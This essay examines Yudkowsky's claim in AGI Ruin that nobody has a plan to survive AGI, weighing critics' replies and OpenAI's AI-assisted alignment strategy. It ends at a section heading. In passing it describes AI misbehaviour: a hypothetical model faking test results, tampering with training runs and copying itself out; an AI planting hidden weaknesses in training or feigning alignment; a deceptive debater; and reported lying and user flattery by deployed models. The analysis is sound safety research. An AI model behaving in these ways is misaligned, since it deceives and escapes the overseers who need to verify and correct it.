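# "There's no plan": Yudkowsky's claim that no one has a plan to survive AGI

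## What Yudkowsky claimed and what he counts as a plan

"There's no plan" opens point 42 of 43 in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a June 2022 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why he expects advanced artificial intelligence to kill everyone. Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, co-founded the nonprofit that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI first aimed to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because it assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think that assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI began working on how to make such systems safe.

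Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. A superintelligence is far more capable than humans at nearly all such work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, at minimum without killing or disempowering people. Most of Yudkowsky's pessimism comes from what he calls the first critical try, the first time anyone runs an AI able to overpower humanity. Researchers can experiment on weaker systems before then and learn from what goes wrong, but if that first system is misaligned, nobody will be able to fix the mistake.

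Yudkowsky thinks the alignment problem can be solved. He expects that people would work it out if they had a century and unlimited retries. He also thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

His standard for "surviving" is also very low. He would accept an AGI that carries out some enormous, useful task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts any outcome with survivors as a solution to alignment. He doesn't require a plan to guarantee safety or specify human values exactly, so objecting that these are impossible doesn't answer his claim.

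Scientists mostly work without a plan. Yudkowsky's example is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, whose organisers thought that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on machines that use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They were far too optimistic, but this did no harm because the field found out and adjusted. His complaint is that this cycle of enthusiasm and correction fails when the first major failure kills the people who would have learned from it, so they have to correct their mistakes beforehand, largely on paper.

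### Points 42 and 43

Point 42 is about "surviving worlds", Yudkowsky's term for possible histories in which humanity lives through the arrival of AGI. He argues that by 2022 such a world would already have had a plan for survival for several decades. He sees no such plan in our world, so he infers that ours is probably not a surviving one.

Put in terms of probability, the argument looks like this, with $S$ for survival, $D$ for doom and $N$ for the observation that there is no plan:

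$$\frac{P(S \mid N)}{P(D \mid N)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(N \mid S)}{P(N \mid D)}$$

The strength of the argument depends on $P(N \mid S)$, the share of surviving worlds that have no plan at this stage. As an invented example, suppose the odds of survival to doom start at 1 to 1, and 80% of doomed worlds lack a plan. If only 1% of surviving worlds lack one, the odds fall to 1 to 80. If 60% lack one, the odds fall only to 3 to 4. Yudkowsky asserts something like the 1% figure but gives no separate argument for it in point 42. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed this premise in his reply.

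"Several decades" is a strict standard, since it requires a plan from the 1990s or earlier, before MIRI was founded and before Yudkowsky became interested in alignment. He may not have meant the figure precisely, since he introduces the essay as a poorly organised list of "individual rants" and exaggerates often in it.

Yudkowsky says that in a surviving world the plan is written down and is not secret. He gives no reasons for either condition in June 2022; the reasons came six months later. Every candidate plan in our world, he writes, fails as soon as he points at the "giant visible gaping holes" in it. He therefore concedes that candidate plans exist, but holds that none can withstand an obvious objection.

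Earlier in the essay, Yudkowsky argues that a developer who builds a weak, safe system has not solved anything, because a less careful one will build a dangerous system some months later. He therefore wants any plan to include a "pivotal act", a single large action, carried out with an aligned AGI, that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned one. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. He says he does not advocate this and uses it to indicate how much power a pivotal act requires. He argues that an AI strong enough for such an act is also strong enough to kill everyone, but its developers must train it while it is too weak to do so and then rely on it continuing to behave well as it gets stronger. He reports that many clever-sounding proposals fail as soon as one asks how they would align a system that powerful. Someone who doubts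 that survival requires a pivotal act will see fewer flaws in the same proposals, so much of the disagreement about plans is about whether such an act is necessary.

In the rest of point 42, Yudkowsky writes that most organisations have no plan because he has not taken the time to yell at them personally. He is being sarcastic, but he is also claiming that these organisations do not become cautious about alignment on their own. He adds that relatively few even realise that they would look better with a "pretend plan", one that could fool effective altruists who are too modest to trust their own doubts. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work.

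That remark makes the claim hard to test. When a company publishes a plan, a sceptic can call it "pretend", and point 42 gives no way to tell a pretend plan from an honest bad one. The only test left is the judgement of a competent critic, and Yudkowsky thinks there are few of those. In point 38 he writes that the AI safety field cannot recognise real progress when it occurs. This makes his own judgement more or less the test, although he grants in point 41 that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken.

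Point 43 describes how people behave in the worlds that survive. Key people there take responsibility for finding the flaws in their own plans, whereas people here think their job is to propose solutions and somebody else's job is to refute them. When someone there raises a problem that might later kill everyone, others respond with a plan to solve it or a reason it won't arise, rather than shrugging and asking how anyone could be sure. Yudkowsky thinks a plan is necessary but far from sufficient, and he expects many of these better worlds to die anyway because the problem is hard to solve on a first try.

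He ends by saying that those worlds will at least die "with more dignity". The phrase goes back to a post of 1 April 2022. Kraus (2025) writes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky used the post to announce, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

### The December 2022 challenge

Six months after the essay, Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, wrote *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (December 2022) to make a point that Yudkowsky wanted to broadcast. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, helped edit it and endorsed its main points. It is the best guide to what Yudkowsky and Soares count as a plan.

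Yudkowsky and Soares were responding to a blog post in which OpenAI described its approach to alignment research, which was to use AI to help align AI. They disagreed with the strategy but wanted to give OpenAI strong public support for having a plan and saying what it was. They also challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same.

A plan, on this account, is useful even if nothing happens as planned. Writing one forces a project to state its crucial assumptions concretely and in one place, so people can notice where they contradict each other. When new information overturns an assumption, people can trace what else has to change. This explains why the plan in point 42 has to be written and public, since outsiders need to read it to find its errors. Bensinger adds that organisations might usefully compete to have the sanest plan.

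The conditions are lenient. A plan may branch where its makers expect to settle some uncertainty later. It may be vague about details that would help others build more capable AI, or about ideas too strange to justify properly in a short public document. It only has to be much more concrete than a resolution to build AGI first and then be especially conscientious about it. This is much less than Yudkowsky demanded in June, when a plan meant something that would let the world survive AGI. The plan described in December is a working document, useful because it lets people see where they are wrong, and any competent organisation could write one in a few weeks without knowing how to solve alignment.

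Yudkowsky's impression was that DeepMind and Anthropic had no plan at all, secret or otherwise, better or worse than OpenAI's. Bensinger, who had not shown either company a draft, warned that the information might be wrong or out of date, and hoped that it was. Soares guessed that individuals at the two companies might well have plans, or pieces of plans, but that the organisations had not agreed on any of them. If so, he thought the organisations should pick one now, with conditional paths if necessary, and write down their disagreements.

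After this post, "there's no plan" can mean that nobody has written and published a plan (the literal reading) or that plans exist but none survives competent criticism (the adequacy reading). Point 42 contains both, since Yudkowsky denies that there is a plan and a few sentences later dismisses the candidates. The distinction matters because, by his own account in praising OpenAI, one leading company had a public plan in 2022. The literal reading was therefore already false of the industry as a whole, and what remained of it was an unchecked impression of two companies. A single document can refute the literal reading, but assessing the adequacy reading requires an argument about whether the plan would work.

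The second half of the challenge invited readers to write their own criticism of OpenAI's plan before Yudkowsky and Soares published theirs, in the hope of making theirs superfluous. This was a sensible way to test whether anyone but Yudkowsky could see the plan's holes, but the results are hard to interpret. One commenter spent about two hours on it and listed assumptions that the plan needed, such as that a failure would give clear warning before it became fatal. The commenter objected most to OpenAI's reliance on trial and error, and also complained that OpenAI had described no way of noticing if nearly any of the listed assumptions turned out false. The commenter found nothing on what the company would do with an aligned AGI, or how that would stop anyone else from building a misaligned one, and concluded that this was "just a meta-plan". A written plan is supposed to make this kind of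 criticism possible. But the response is weak evidence that others can find the holes independently, because the commenter credited several of the points to MIRI.

The complaint about other developers exposes another gap, because point 42 is about whether worlds have plans and the December post is about whether companies do. A company could have an excellent plan for aligning its own AGI and still leave the world without a plan if its competitors keep developing theirs.

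### MIRI's own lack of a plan

When a reader asked in the comments what MIRI's current plan was, a staff member replied, about an organisational plan for solving alignment, "we don't currently have one." The staff member wrote with input from colleagues but did not speak for all of them. MIRI had staked everything on a set of research directions from 2017 to 2020, and decided in late 2020 that they were moving too slowly to offer significant hope. Since then Yudkowsky and Soares had mostly been explaining their thinking to others while watching for promising ideas. MIRI helped find funding for any idea that seemed at all hopeful, but knew of none good enough to commit the organisation to.

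The staff member's defence was that plans are crucial for organisations trying to build AGI, and MIRI was not advancing that work. For organisations that were, the staff member recommended whichever pivotal act would be easiest to align an AI to perform. Another commenter found this alarming, saying that such an act demands very good judgement and that people who work on making AI more capable have shown the opposite. One reader replied to the defence that MIRI wanted to build a safe AGI itself and ought to know what it would do if it or somebody else were about to succeed. Another thought it reasonable for a very small group that was not building anything to have no plan in that sense, and noted that MIRI had published far more on the question than the big companies had.

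This seems an adequate defence against the charge of hypocrisy, since the duty to explain to the public how a dangerous machine will stay safe falls on whoever builds it, not on a bystander who calls it dangerous. But point 42 is a factual claim, and MIRI's admission is evidence for it, because MIRI had worked on alignment for nearly twenty years and had looked for a plan without finding one. The admission is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's explanation that plans are absent because organisations lack any inner voice of caution. MIRI had plenty of caution and still had no plan, so the difficulty of the problem must be at least part of the reason.

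### Restatements since 2022

Yudkowsky's view of alignment itself has hardly changed. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* says it is very unlikely that alignment research will progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. One commenter objected that perhaps ten to twenty people, many with similar backgrounds, had ever tried original approaches to the problem, so their lack of success is weak evidence that it cannot be solved in time.

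The clearest dated restatement with Yudkowsky's name on it is *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject from August 2025 that he co-wrote with five others. *The Problem* states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's present understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. This amounts to the adequacy reading, because if every current method leads to extinction, so does every plan that relies on one. Yudkowsky and his co-authors also write that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

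Yudkowsky's proposed remedy has changed. In 2022 he wrote that he saw no option for everyone to hold back from building AGI. Even if all the powerful actors refrained, that would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He mentioned that exception without developing it. Three years later, a worldwide halt had become the main recommendation, and *The Problem* lists among its key points that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. Yudkowsky titled an essay of 13 April 2026 *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

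None of this reflects new optimism about the technology. Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, still thinks there is a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Yudkowsky's position by 2026 is roughly that nobody has a plan for building superintelligence and surviving it, and that people should plan not to build it. MIRI's call for an international halt is written down and public, as point 42 requires, though it came decades later than Yudkowsky says it should have.

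## Does survival require a plan?

Even if Yudkowsky is right that nobody has a plan, how strongly that points to doom depends on how many surviving worlds also lack one. The table shows two worked examples of the inference in point 42. Both use invented figures and start from even odds of survival and doom.

| | Most survivors have a plan | Hardly anyone has a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a surviving world lacks a plan | 0.1 | 0.9 |
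| Chance that a doomed world lacks a plan | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Share of all worlds that have a plan | 60% | 7.5% |
| Survival among worlds with a plan | 75% | 67% |
| Survival among worlds without a plan | 12.5% | 49% |

The bottom row gives the chance of survival for a world like ours, which has no plan. Because the odds of survival start out even, this is the first figure in each column divided by the sum of the first two: $0.1/(0.1+0.7)$ is 12.5%, and $0.9/(0.9+0.95)$ is about 49%. In the left-hand column, most worlds have a plan by now, so lacking one greatly lowers the chance of survival. Lacking one barely changes that chance in the right-hand column, where almost no world has a plan. Worlds with a plan are about equally likely to survive in both columns, so Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about how well worlds do without one.

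If a plan improves a world's chances of survival at all, then plans are more common among worlds that survive, and learning that ours lacks one has to lower our estimate of its chances by some amount. But it is easy to lower the estimate too far. Nobody has a plan partly because the problem is hard, and a reader who has already lowered their estimate because of the technical difficulties earlier in Yudkowsky's list shouldn't count those difficulties again at point 42.

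### What surviving worlds look like

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, replied to the whole list later in June, with 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. Disagreement 26, which is three sentences long, responds to point 42. Christiano doesn't think surviving worlds have a plan in the sense Yudkowsky is looking for. He doubts that Yudkowsky understands what successful plans look like in practice, and he sees no reason to defer to him on the matter. He warns that he mostly states his disagreements without argument, and he gives none here. Yudkowsky had given no argument for his figure either, so at this point both positions rest on impressions of what surviving worlds are like.

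Christiano is still concerned about the missing plan. In agreement 18 he writes that no current plan for aligning AI has a particularly high probability of working without a lot of iteration and modification. As he describes it, people roughly intend to learn about alignment and improve their approach if it turns out to be a real problem. He thinks a clearer plan further in advance would be better if the problem is severe and arrives quickly. People would still have to adapt, but they would be much better off starting with a plan that could work on paper.

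A commenter under the post presumed that Christiano thought there was a plan, though one that fell short of Yudkowsky's standards, and asked what it was. The commenter guessed that the known approaches have holes, that Christiano has ideas for fixing them, and that the plan is to work on the holes and not deploy powerful AGI until someone has fixed them. The commenter added that a written, non-secret plan would be a noticeable comfort.

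Christiano accepted very little of this. He wrote that nobody knows whether various approaches that look obvious now will work with effort, and that no existing plan both had acceptable odds of success and could survive close criticism. He also would not say there was "a plan" to hold back deployment until the holes were fixed. Many people hoped for that, and had thought about how to build enough agreement about the risk to delay deployment by 0.5 to 2 years if things looked dangerous. Some had also thought about more difficult measures that might delay it longer.

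The most prominent critic of the list therefore agreed with point 42 on the adequacy reading, but rejected the inference. He wrote that most worlds, whether or not they survive, lack the kind of plan Yudkowsky is asking about, which puts him in the right-hand column of the table. He did grant that the best worlds have many very good plans and extensive analysis of how they would play out, even if plans aren't the biggest influence on decisions there. He would give such a world a very low probability of doom even if alignment were impossible in principle, presumably because its people would find that out and not build AGI. The lack of a plan therefore shows that we don't live in one of the best worlds. If the best worlds make up a tenth of all surviving worlds, the first figure in the table is 0.9.

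*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023), written for a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, sums up the exchange differently. The reviewer writes that, to a first approximation, Yudkowsky thinks there is no plan, while Christiano thinks the plan is "prosaic" alignment, which means trying to align systems built with roughly today's machine-learning methods. The reviewer correctly identifies the research Christiano favoured, but credits him with more confidence in it as a plan than he expressed in the comments.

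Another commenter thought the argument was more about how much detail something needs to count as a plan than about holes. "Keep doing alignment research until the problem is solved" is a plan of sorts. Whether it has a hole depends on how hard alignment is, and therefore on everything else the two men disagree about. Christiano guessed that if alignment is hard, what people end up doing won't follow any existing plan very closely, whether or not they succeed. He thought it was reasonably likely to match one at a very high level, and he expected the same even in much better worlds with plenty of plans. That December, Yudkowsky and Soares asked the companies for something close to a high-level plan that people revise as they go, so some of this dispute is about what the word "plan" means.

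An objection to one version of a proposal doesn't show that the proposal will fail, because future researchers can choose a different version. In disagreement 13, Christiano complains that Yudkowsky moves from "this technique doesn't immediately solve the problem" to pessimism about whether research on it will help at all. To predict failure, a critic has to engage with the strongest existing version and then ask whether the objection will stay hard to overcome as people learn more. This is a good reply to point 42 read as a forecast. It is a weaker reply to point 42 read as a description of 2022, since a proposal that relies on unknown people to fill its holes later still has holes.

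Staff at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reached much the same conclusion as Christiano. In August 2022, eight members of its alignment team published their reactions to every item on the list, as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Point 42 was among the four they disagreed with most. They said the kind of plan they thought Yudkowsky had in mind "does not seem necessary for a world to survive", though they, like Christiano's commenters, were guessing at what he meant.

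This is weak evidence about which column is right. The eight spoke for themselves and not for DeepMind, they worked for a company developing advanced AI, and at least two had seen Christiano's post, which they cited in their comments. Some rated Yudkowsky's original wording, while others rated a one- or two-sentence summary. They noted that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much danger it implied, and wished they had collected a separate score for each.

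Another of the four points, Yudkowsky's claim that survival requires a pivotal act, is more useful. The DeepMind team agreed that something has to end the period of acute risk, but disagreed that a small number of actors must do it in one discrete, unilateral step. One respondent thought an understandable strategy on a human timescale was probably enough. Another thought AGI would be better used to explain the risks of misalignment, improve regulation or speed up alignment research. Christiano had similarly argued that aligned AI systems could lower the risk in many ways, none of them pivotal. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the opportunities that an unaligned AI might exploit to grow explosively.

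This supplies some of the argument that disagreement 26 lacks. A project that has to secure survival through a single overwhelming act needs to know in detail what it will do, but if survival can come from many smaller measures by companies, governments and researchers, a world might survive without anyone having written down the whole plan beforehand. It is unclear whether the smaller measures would be enough, and the team listed how powerful a system or plan has to be to save the world among its main uncertainties.

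### Learning before the first critical try

The best-known counterexample in the thread under Christiano's post was the Wright brothers. A commenter suggested that their plan for solving flight, which worked, would not have counted as a plan by Yudkowsky's standards.

Someone answered that Yudkowsky agrees that trial and error usually works very well, and insists on detailed plans for alignment only because people have to succeed at it the first time. This describes his view fairly, and it refutes the analogy as it stands, because an early aeroplane that crashed killed at most the people in or near it, and everyone else could study the wreckage.

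Christiano's disagreement 1 is a stronger objection, because he accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try. He denies that researchers can't learn anything from experiments and failures before then, and accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. Researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, standards of interpretability (understanding what goes on inside an AI system) that they couldn't yet meet, and open theoretical questions to work on. The Wrights likewise spent several seasons flying gliders before they fitted an engine.

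People would need something like a complete solution on paper if they couldn't experiment on the problem before the one attempt that counts. If they can experiment on weaker systems, the plan can be much less complete, because the experiments will provide some of the answers. This is the most plausible reason to think that a fair number of the worlds where humanity survives have no detailed plan decades ahead.

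Experiments on weaker systems are useful only if their lessons carry over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky's point 14 is that some problems may first appear in fully dangerous conditions, and it was among the points the DeepMind team agreed with most. One respondent called it "misleadingly true", because researchers can create analogous examples before the first critical try. Another addressed the related claim that many problems won't arise naturally in weak systems, and suggested looking for early examples, such as systems that tamper with their own reward or learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. A third expected many problems to show up early and many others to appear only later, or to change in kind as they grew.

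An analogue has to resemble the real thing in the right respects, and nobody can check that directly beforehand. Christiano concedes that reality doesn't clearly show which analogies are right. But he has a good answer for one important case, an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky worries that such deception would hide every other problem. Christiano replies that people can study it in advance. He argues that if they don't solve it, they will die whatever else was wrong, and if they do, they can then study the other problems. A commenter added that AI systems may attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give people some chances to learn.

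His other concession matters more for whether survival takes a plan. In most engineering, companies have to fix a product that doesn't work. Christiano expects that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they won't have to solve it until it is too late. He concludes that the institutional problem is vastly harder than usual, though the scientific problem is not much harder, and that people will have to rely more than usual on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions.

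If this is right, a project still needs much of what Yudkowsky wanted from a plan. If failure won't stop the project on its own, someone has to decide beforehand, while there is still time to act, which experimental results would stop it. One DeepMind respondent made a similar point about the first critical try, and mostly agreed that developers must get alignment right at that stage, but thought this might "lean heavily" on holding capability back until they do. A project that intends to learn by experiment doesn't need a finished solution, but it does need some way to wait for the results.

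### Aligning each model after the last

By 2026, people arguing about iteration had several more years of AI development to draw on. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, which a LessWrong user called lc posted that April, makes the clearest case for surviving without a complete plan. It goes through Yudkowsky's list point by point but skips the points about the state of the field, including point 42. lc isn't an alignment researcher and still agrees with most of the list.

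Yudkowsky had argued that running a highly intelligent system is drastically different from running a less intelligent one, so methods that work on the weaker system may fail on the stronger one. lc accepts this but thinks it is the wrong comparison. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 is certainly harder to align than its 2020 predecessor, GPT-3, but nobody needs GPT-3's alignment methods to work on GPT-5.4. Developers only have to get from about GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and so on at an accelerating pace, using each new model to help improve their methods. lc describes this as AI companies' main safety story. As of April 2026, lc saw no sign of the sudden leap in capability that would make this approach fail, even though developers already relied heavily on AI in their own research.

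Christiano had expected something like this. In disagreement 9 he wrote that no foreseeable way of building AI requires one big transfer from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training as intelligence gradually increases. He also predicted that early transformative systems would learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large projects, at first with many humans involved. lc thinks this describes AI development in 2026 very well, and was more impressed with Christiano and less impressed with Yudkowsky after rereading both essays.

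A commenter on lc's essay gave a reason why a run of successes might not show that nobody needs a plan in advance. Suppose an AI system poses no danger until its capability crosses some threshold, and the danger rises from there. If capability starts 50 units below the threshold and climbs one unit a month, every model seems fairly harmless and every safety method seems to work for 50 months. The commenter imagined GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 all seeming safe in this way. The next step, no larger than the earlier ones, produces a GPT-6.2 that fakes its test results until the company starts using it internally, tampers with later training runs and copies itself out.

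The first 50 months would look the same if the threshold were 500 months away. A clean record does little more than rule out thresholds that developers have already passed. The example favors this conclusion by assuming that no model before the last one gives any warning. If weaker models try to fake their results and get caught, their developers learn something about the threshold before reaching it. Failures that researchers have caught and understood are therefore better evidence about the threshold than a long period in which nothing went wrong.

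Another commenter on the essay mentioned milder failures in OpenAI's o3, which has a reputation for lying, and in some of Anthropic's Claude models, which tend to flatter their users. The commenter thought these were acceptable as intermediate failures but worrying for anyone who claims that developers are handling each step well. The same person compared iteration to protecting a house from a very intelligent thief. A wall or a decoy helps for a while, but the householder keeps making the thief cleverer and hopes to improve the defences before the thief does anything drastic. A third commenter, writing about Anthropic, argued that the tests for misalignment depend on models being too weak to hide it.

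lc doesn't claim that iteration is bound to work, and says it may prove a false promise. Whether it does depends on how powerful a system developers can build before their current methods lose control of it. lc's complaint is that nothing in Yudkowsky's list helps to answer this, because it relies on phrases like "sufficiently powerful" and "dangerous level of intelligence" without saying where those levels lie. The complaint is fair. If no amount of success with weaker models could count against Yudkowsky's view, then success with weaker models can't be used to judge it, and his confidence has to come from somewhere else. But the developers need to know where the threshold is more than he does, since they are the ones who propose to approach it one model at a time.

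Small steps also depend on progress staying gradual. The reviewer in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests modelling AI's contribution to its own improvement as the larger of two hyperbolas. One represents AI that helps researchers in mundane ways, for instance through better tools, and the other represents AI designed as well as possible for improving itself. An invented example, with $t$ in years and $c$ for capability, is

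$$c(t) = \max\left(\frac{10}{20-t},\ \frac{1}{10-t}\right)$$

The first term is larger until $t \approx 8.9$, and until then the second makes no difference. When the second overtakes it, capability doesn't jump, but its growth rate rises from about 9% a year to about 90%, and the date at which the formula goes to infinity moves from year 20 to year 10. Developers who had kept up comfortably for nearly nine years would have little more than one year left. Studying the sources of ordinary progress beforehand would not have let them predict when the change would come.

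Christiano may have become less confident that the change will be gradual. He has defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A commenter on lc's essay, who had talked to Christiano a few days earlier, reported that he now thought a slow takeoff only 40% likely. If the report is accurate, Christiano, whose forecasting record lc praises, thinks a faster takeoff is more likely than not, which would leave less time between one model and the next to find out what went wrong.

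## The companies' plans to align AI with the help of AI

The leading companies still intend to follow roughly the strategy that Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). They wrote that nobody knew of a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was probably very difficult. They proposed instead to build an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and to align it well enough that people could hand over most of the work, an approach called AI-assisted alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with this strategy in 2022 but praised OpenAI for publishing it.

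### The three steps

The first step is to train AI on human feedback, which OpenAI was already doing. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model give more of the kinds of answers they liked. OpenAI had used this method to make a version of GPT-3 called InstructGPT, which people preferred to an ordinary model a hundred times larger. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

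Feedback only helps if the people giving it can tell a good answer from a bad one. Hardly anyone can find every flaw in a large program, and a model rewarded for impressing people may learn to tell them what they want to hear. The second step is therefore to train models that help people judge. OpenAI had trained a model to criticise its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. OpenAI hoped to repeat this, with each assistant helping people supervise a task they couldn't judge alone.

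In the third step, the AI does alignment research, including finding better ways to align its successors. People gradually stop doing research themselves and review the AI's work instead.

OpenAI listed several limitations of its strategy, the last of which could make the whole strategy fail. A model that can help significantly with alignment research might be no easier to align than AGI. In that case, even the weakest useful model would be too dangerous to use unless it was properly aligned, so researchers would have to solve alignment before AI could help them with it.

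### Whether anyone can trust the helper

People at or close to MIRI often argue that good alignment research takes the ability to plan creatively towards a goal, and that an AI with that ability is already the kind to worry about. Leike replied in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, posted in December 2022, the same month as MIRI's challenge. He thought that much weaker systems could clearly help, and that researchers would be able to demonstrate this with fairly mundane ones. His example was an AI that proves theorems, because a simple program can check every proof, and such systems now exist.

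He also thought the helper would be easier to align than a general-purpose agent. It could know little about biology or human society, work without an internet connection, and have no long-term goals or lasting memory. It wouldn't have to be fully aligned, since people would mistrust its work and throw out whatever they couldn't rigorously check.

Leike conceded that alignment research is a sensitive job to give to an AI. The results influence how developers build the next system, so a misaligned helper could use them to gain power over people. Most of his precautions limit only what the helper can do directly, so protection against bad advice has to come from checking its work.

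### Whether checking is easier than producing

OpenAI claimed that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it". Leike defended this as an instance of a general rule that work is easier to evaluate than to produce. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are much easier to verify than to find. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build.

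His most relevant evidence came from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Two committees that judged the same papers in an experiment still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But NeurIPS rejects roughly three-quarters of submissions, and two committees rejecting papers at random at that rate would agree a little over 60% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, because both committees could have the same blind spot.

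Leike gave some exceptions himself. It is easier to write your signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. More worryingly, work designed to fool the reviewer may be much harder to check than honest work. A malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. Leike wrote that if people are afraid to run code before reviewing it, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw.

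Honest claims can also be hard to check. For example, an AI might assert that a large number is prime. Refuting this in a debate means finding a divisor, which can be extremely difficult. Leike proposed rejecting any claim that lacks adequate evidence, even if it turns out to be true. This is safe but loses some useful work, and he thought alignment research could tolerate the loss.

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's safety team (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), explains that a dishonest AI debater can break an easy question into many hard ones, so that its opponent can't tell which contains the error. DeepMind has made some progress on this with a new version of debate, in which the opponent puts a probability on each smaller claim. The dishonest debater then has to say which probability is unreasonable, but it can't, because it has hidden the answer from itself too.

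Their results with human judges were mixed. Evidence gathered by an AI greatly helped people check facts. But when the judges also saw the AI's reasoning and confidence, they could come to trust it too much, and their accuracy fell. This is a counterexample to the assumption in OpenAI's second step that more help makes for better judges.

*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. The easiest include experiments with measurable outcomes, and the hardest include arguments about how a system much smarter than the reader will behave. AI-assisted alignment will need some of those arguments.

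### A plan to make a plan

The commenter on *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* who called OpenAI's document "just a meta-plan" paraphrased it roughly as admitting that alignment seems hard, building an AI to make us smarter, and trying again. OpenAI had said it was underinvesting in interpretability, but the commenter couldn't find any step of the plan that would fail without interpretability. This was like reading a proof that never uses one of the theorem's assumptions, which usually means something is wrong with the proof.

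I don't think being a meta-plan is a fatal defect.

Hiring a research team is also a plan to make a plan, and nobody objects to it for that reason. But an employer doesn't normally need the new staff to invent a way to check whether they are honest, as the companies would need their AIs to do.

The same commenter's demand for tests is harder to answer. The commenter wrote that OpenAI should publish predictions that could prove its assumptions false, and have a system for changing course if those predictions failed. Leike's closest reply was that OpenAI was measuring its progress. One measurement compared the flaws a model could recognise in its own work with the flaws it pointed out when asked. The gap was surprisingly small, which suggested that models weren't hiding much, but it didn't shrink as models got larger. This measurement is sensible, but Leike didn't say how large the gap would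 have to get before OpenAI gave up on the strategy.

Nobody yet has a good test for the most important assumption, that the helper isn't just pretending to be aligned. Shah and Farquhar write that an evaluation that could withstand such deception would be hugely important but seems very intractable to build.

### The race against capability research

An AI that can do alignment research can probably also do research on making AI more capable. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes Leike conceding in March 2022 that a system similar in design to his alignment helper might speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment.

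Suppose that at the old pace of progress, developers would take $g$ months to get from the first useful helper to the first model too dangerous to run without a solution. If the helper makes alignment research $s$ times faster and capability progress $k$ times faster, the alignment work they finish in that period, measured in months at the old pace, is

$$W = g \times \frac{s}{k}$$

If $g = 12$ and AI speeds up both alignment and capability work by a factor of 5, the companies get twelve months' worth of alignment work done in 2.4 months, the same amount they would have done without the AI. AI assistance increases the total only if it speeds up alignment more than capability.

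It might. Capability also depends on computing power, which faster research doesn't directly supply, though Leike didn't put much weight on this argument. He relied more on the argument that a company with automated researchers can move computer chips from one kind of research to the other. He expected that asking for more chips would be much easier than asking colleagues to stop work they were excited about. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, similarly told Wiblin that an AI that greatly accelerates capability research should do the same for alignment, as long as the company is willing to devote the computing power to it.

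OpenAI soon tested that willingness when it set up a Superalignment team in July 2023 under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. Leike explained in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the team aimed to solve superintelligence alignment by mid-2027, and that OpenAI had committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* welcomed this as a serious commitment but doubted that the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier.

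The team lasted ten months. OpenAI dissolved it after Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike, who went to Anthropic, said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and *Fortune* reported, from unnamed sources, that it never received the promised share. The episode counts against assuming that a company will move its resources to alignment when the time comes, though it doesn't show that AI-assisted alignment can't work.

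### What the companies plan now

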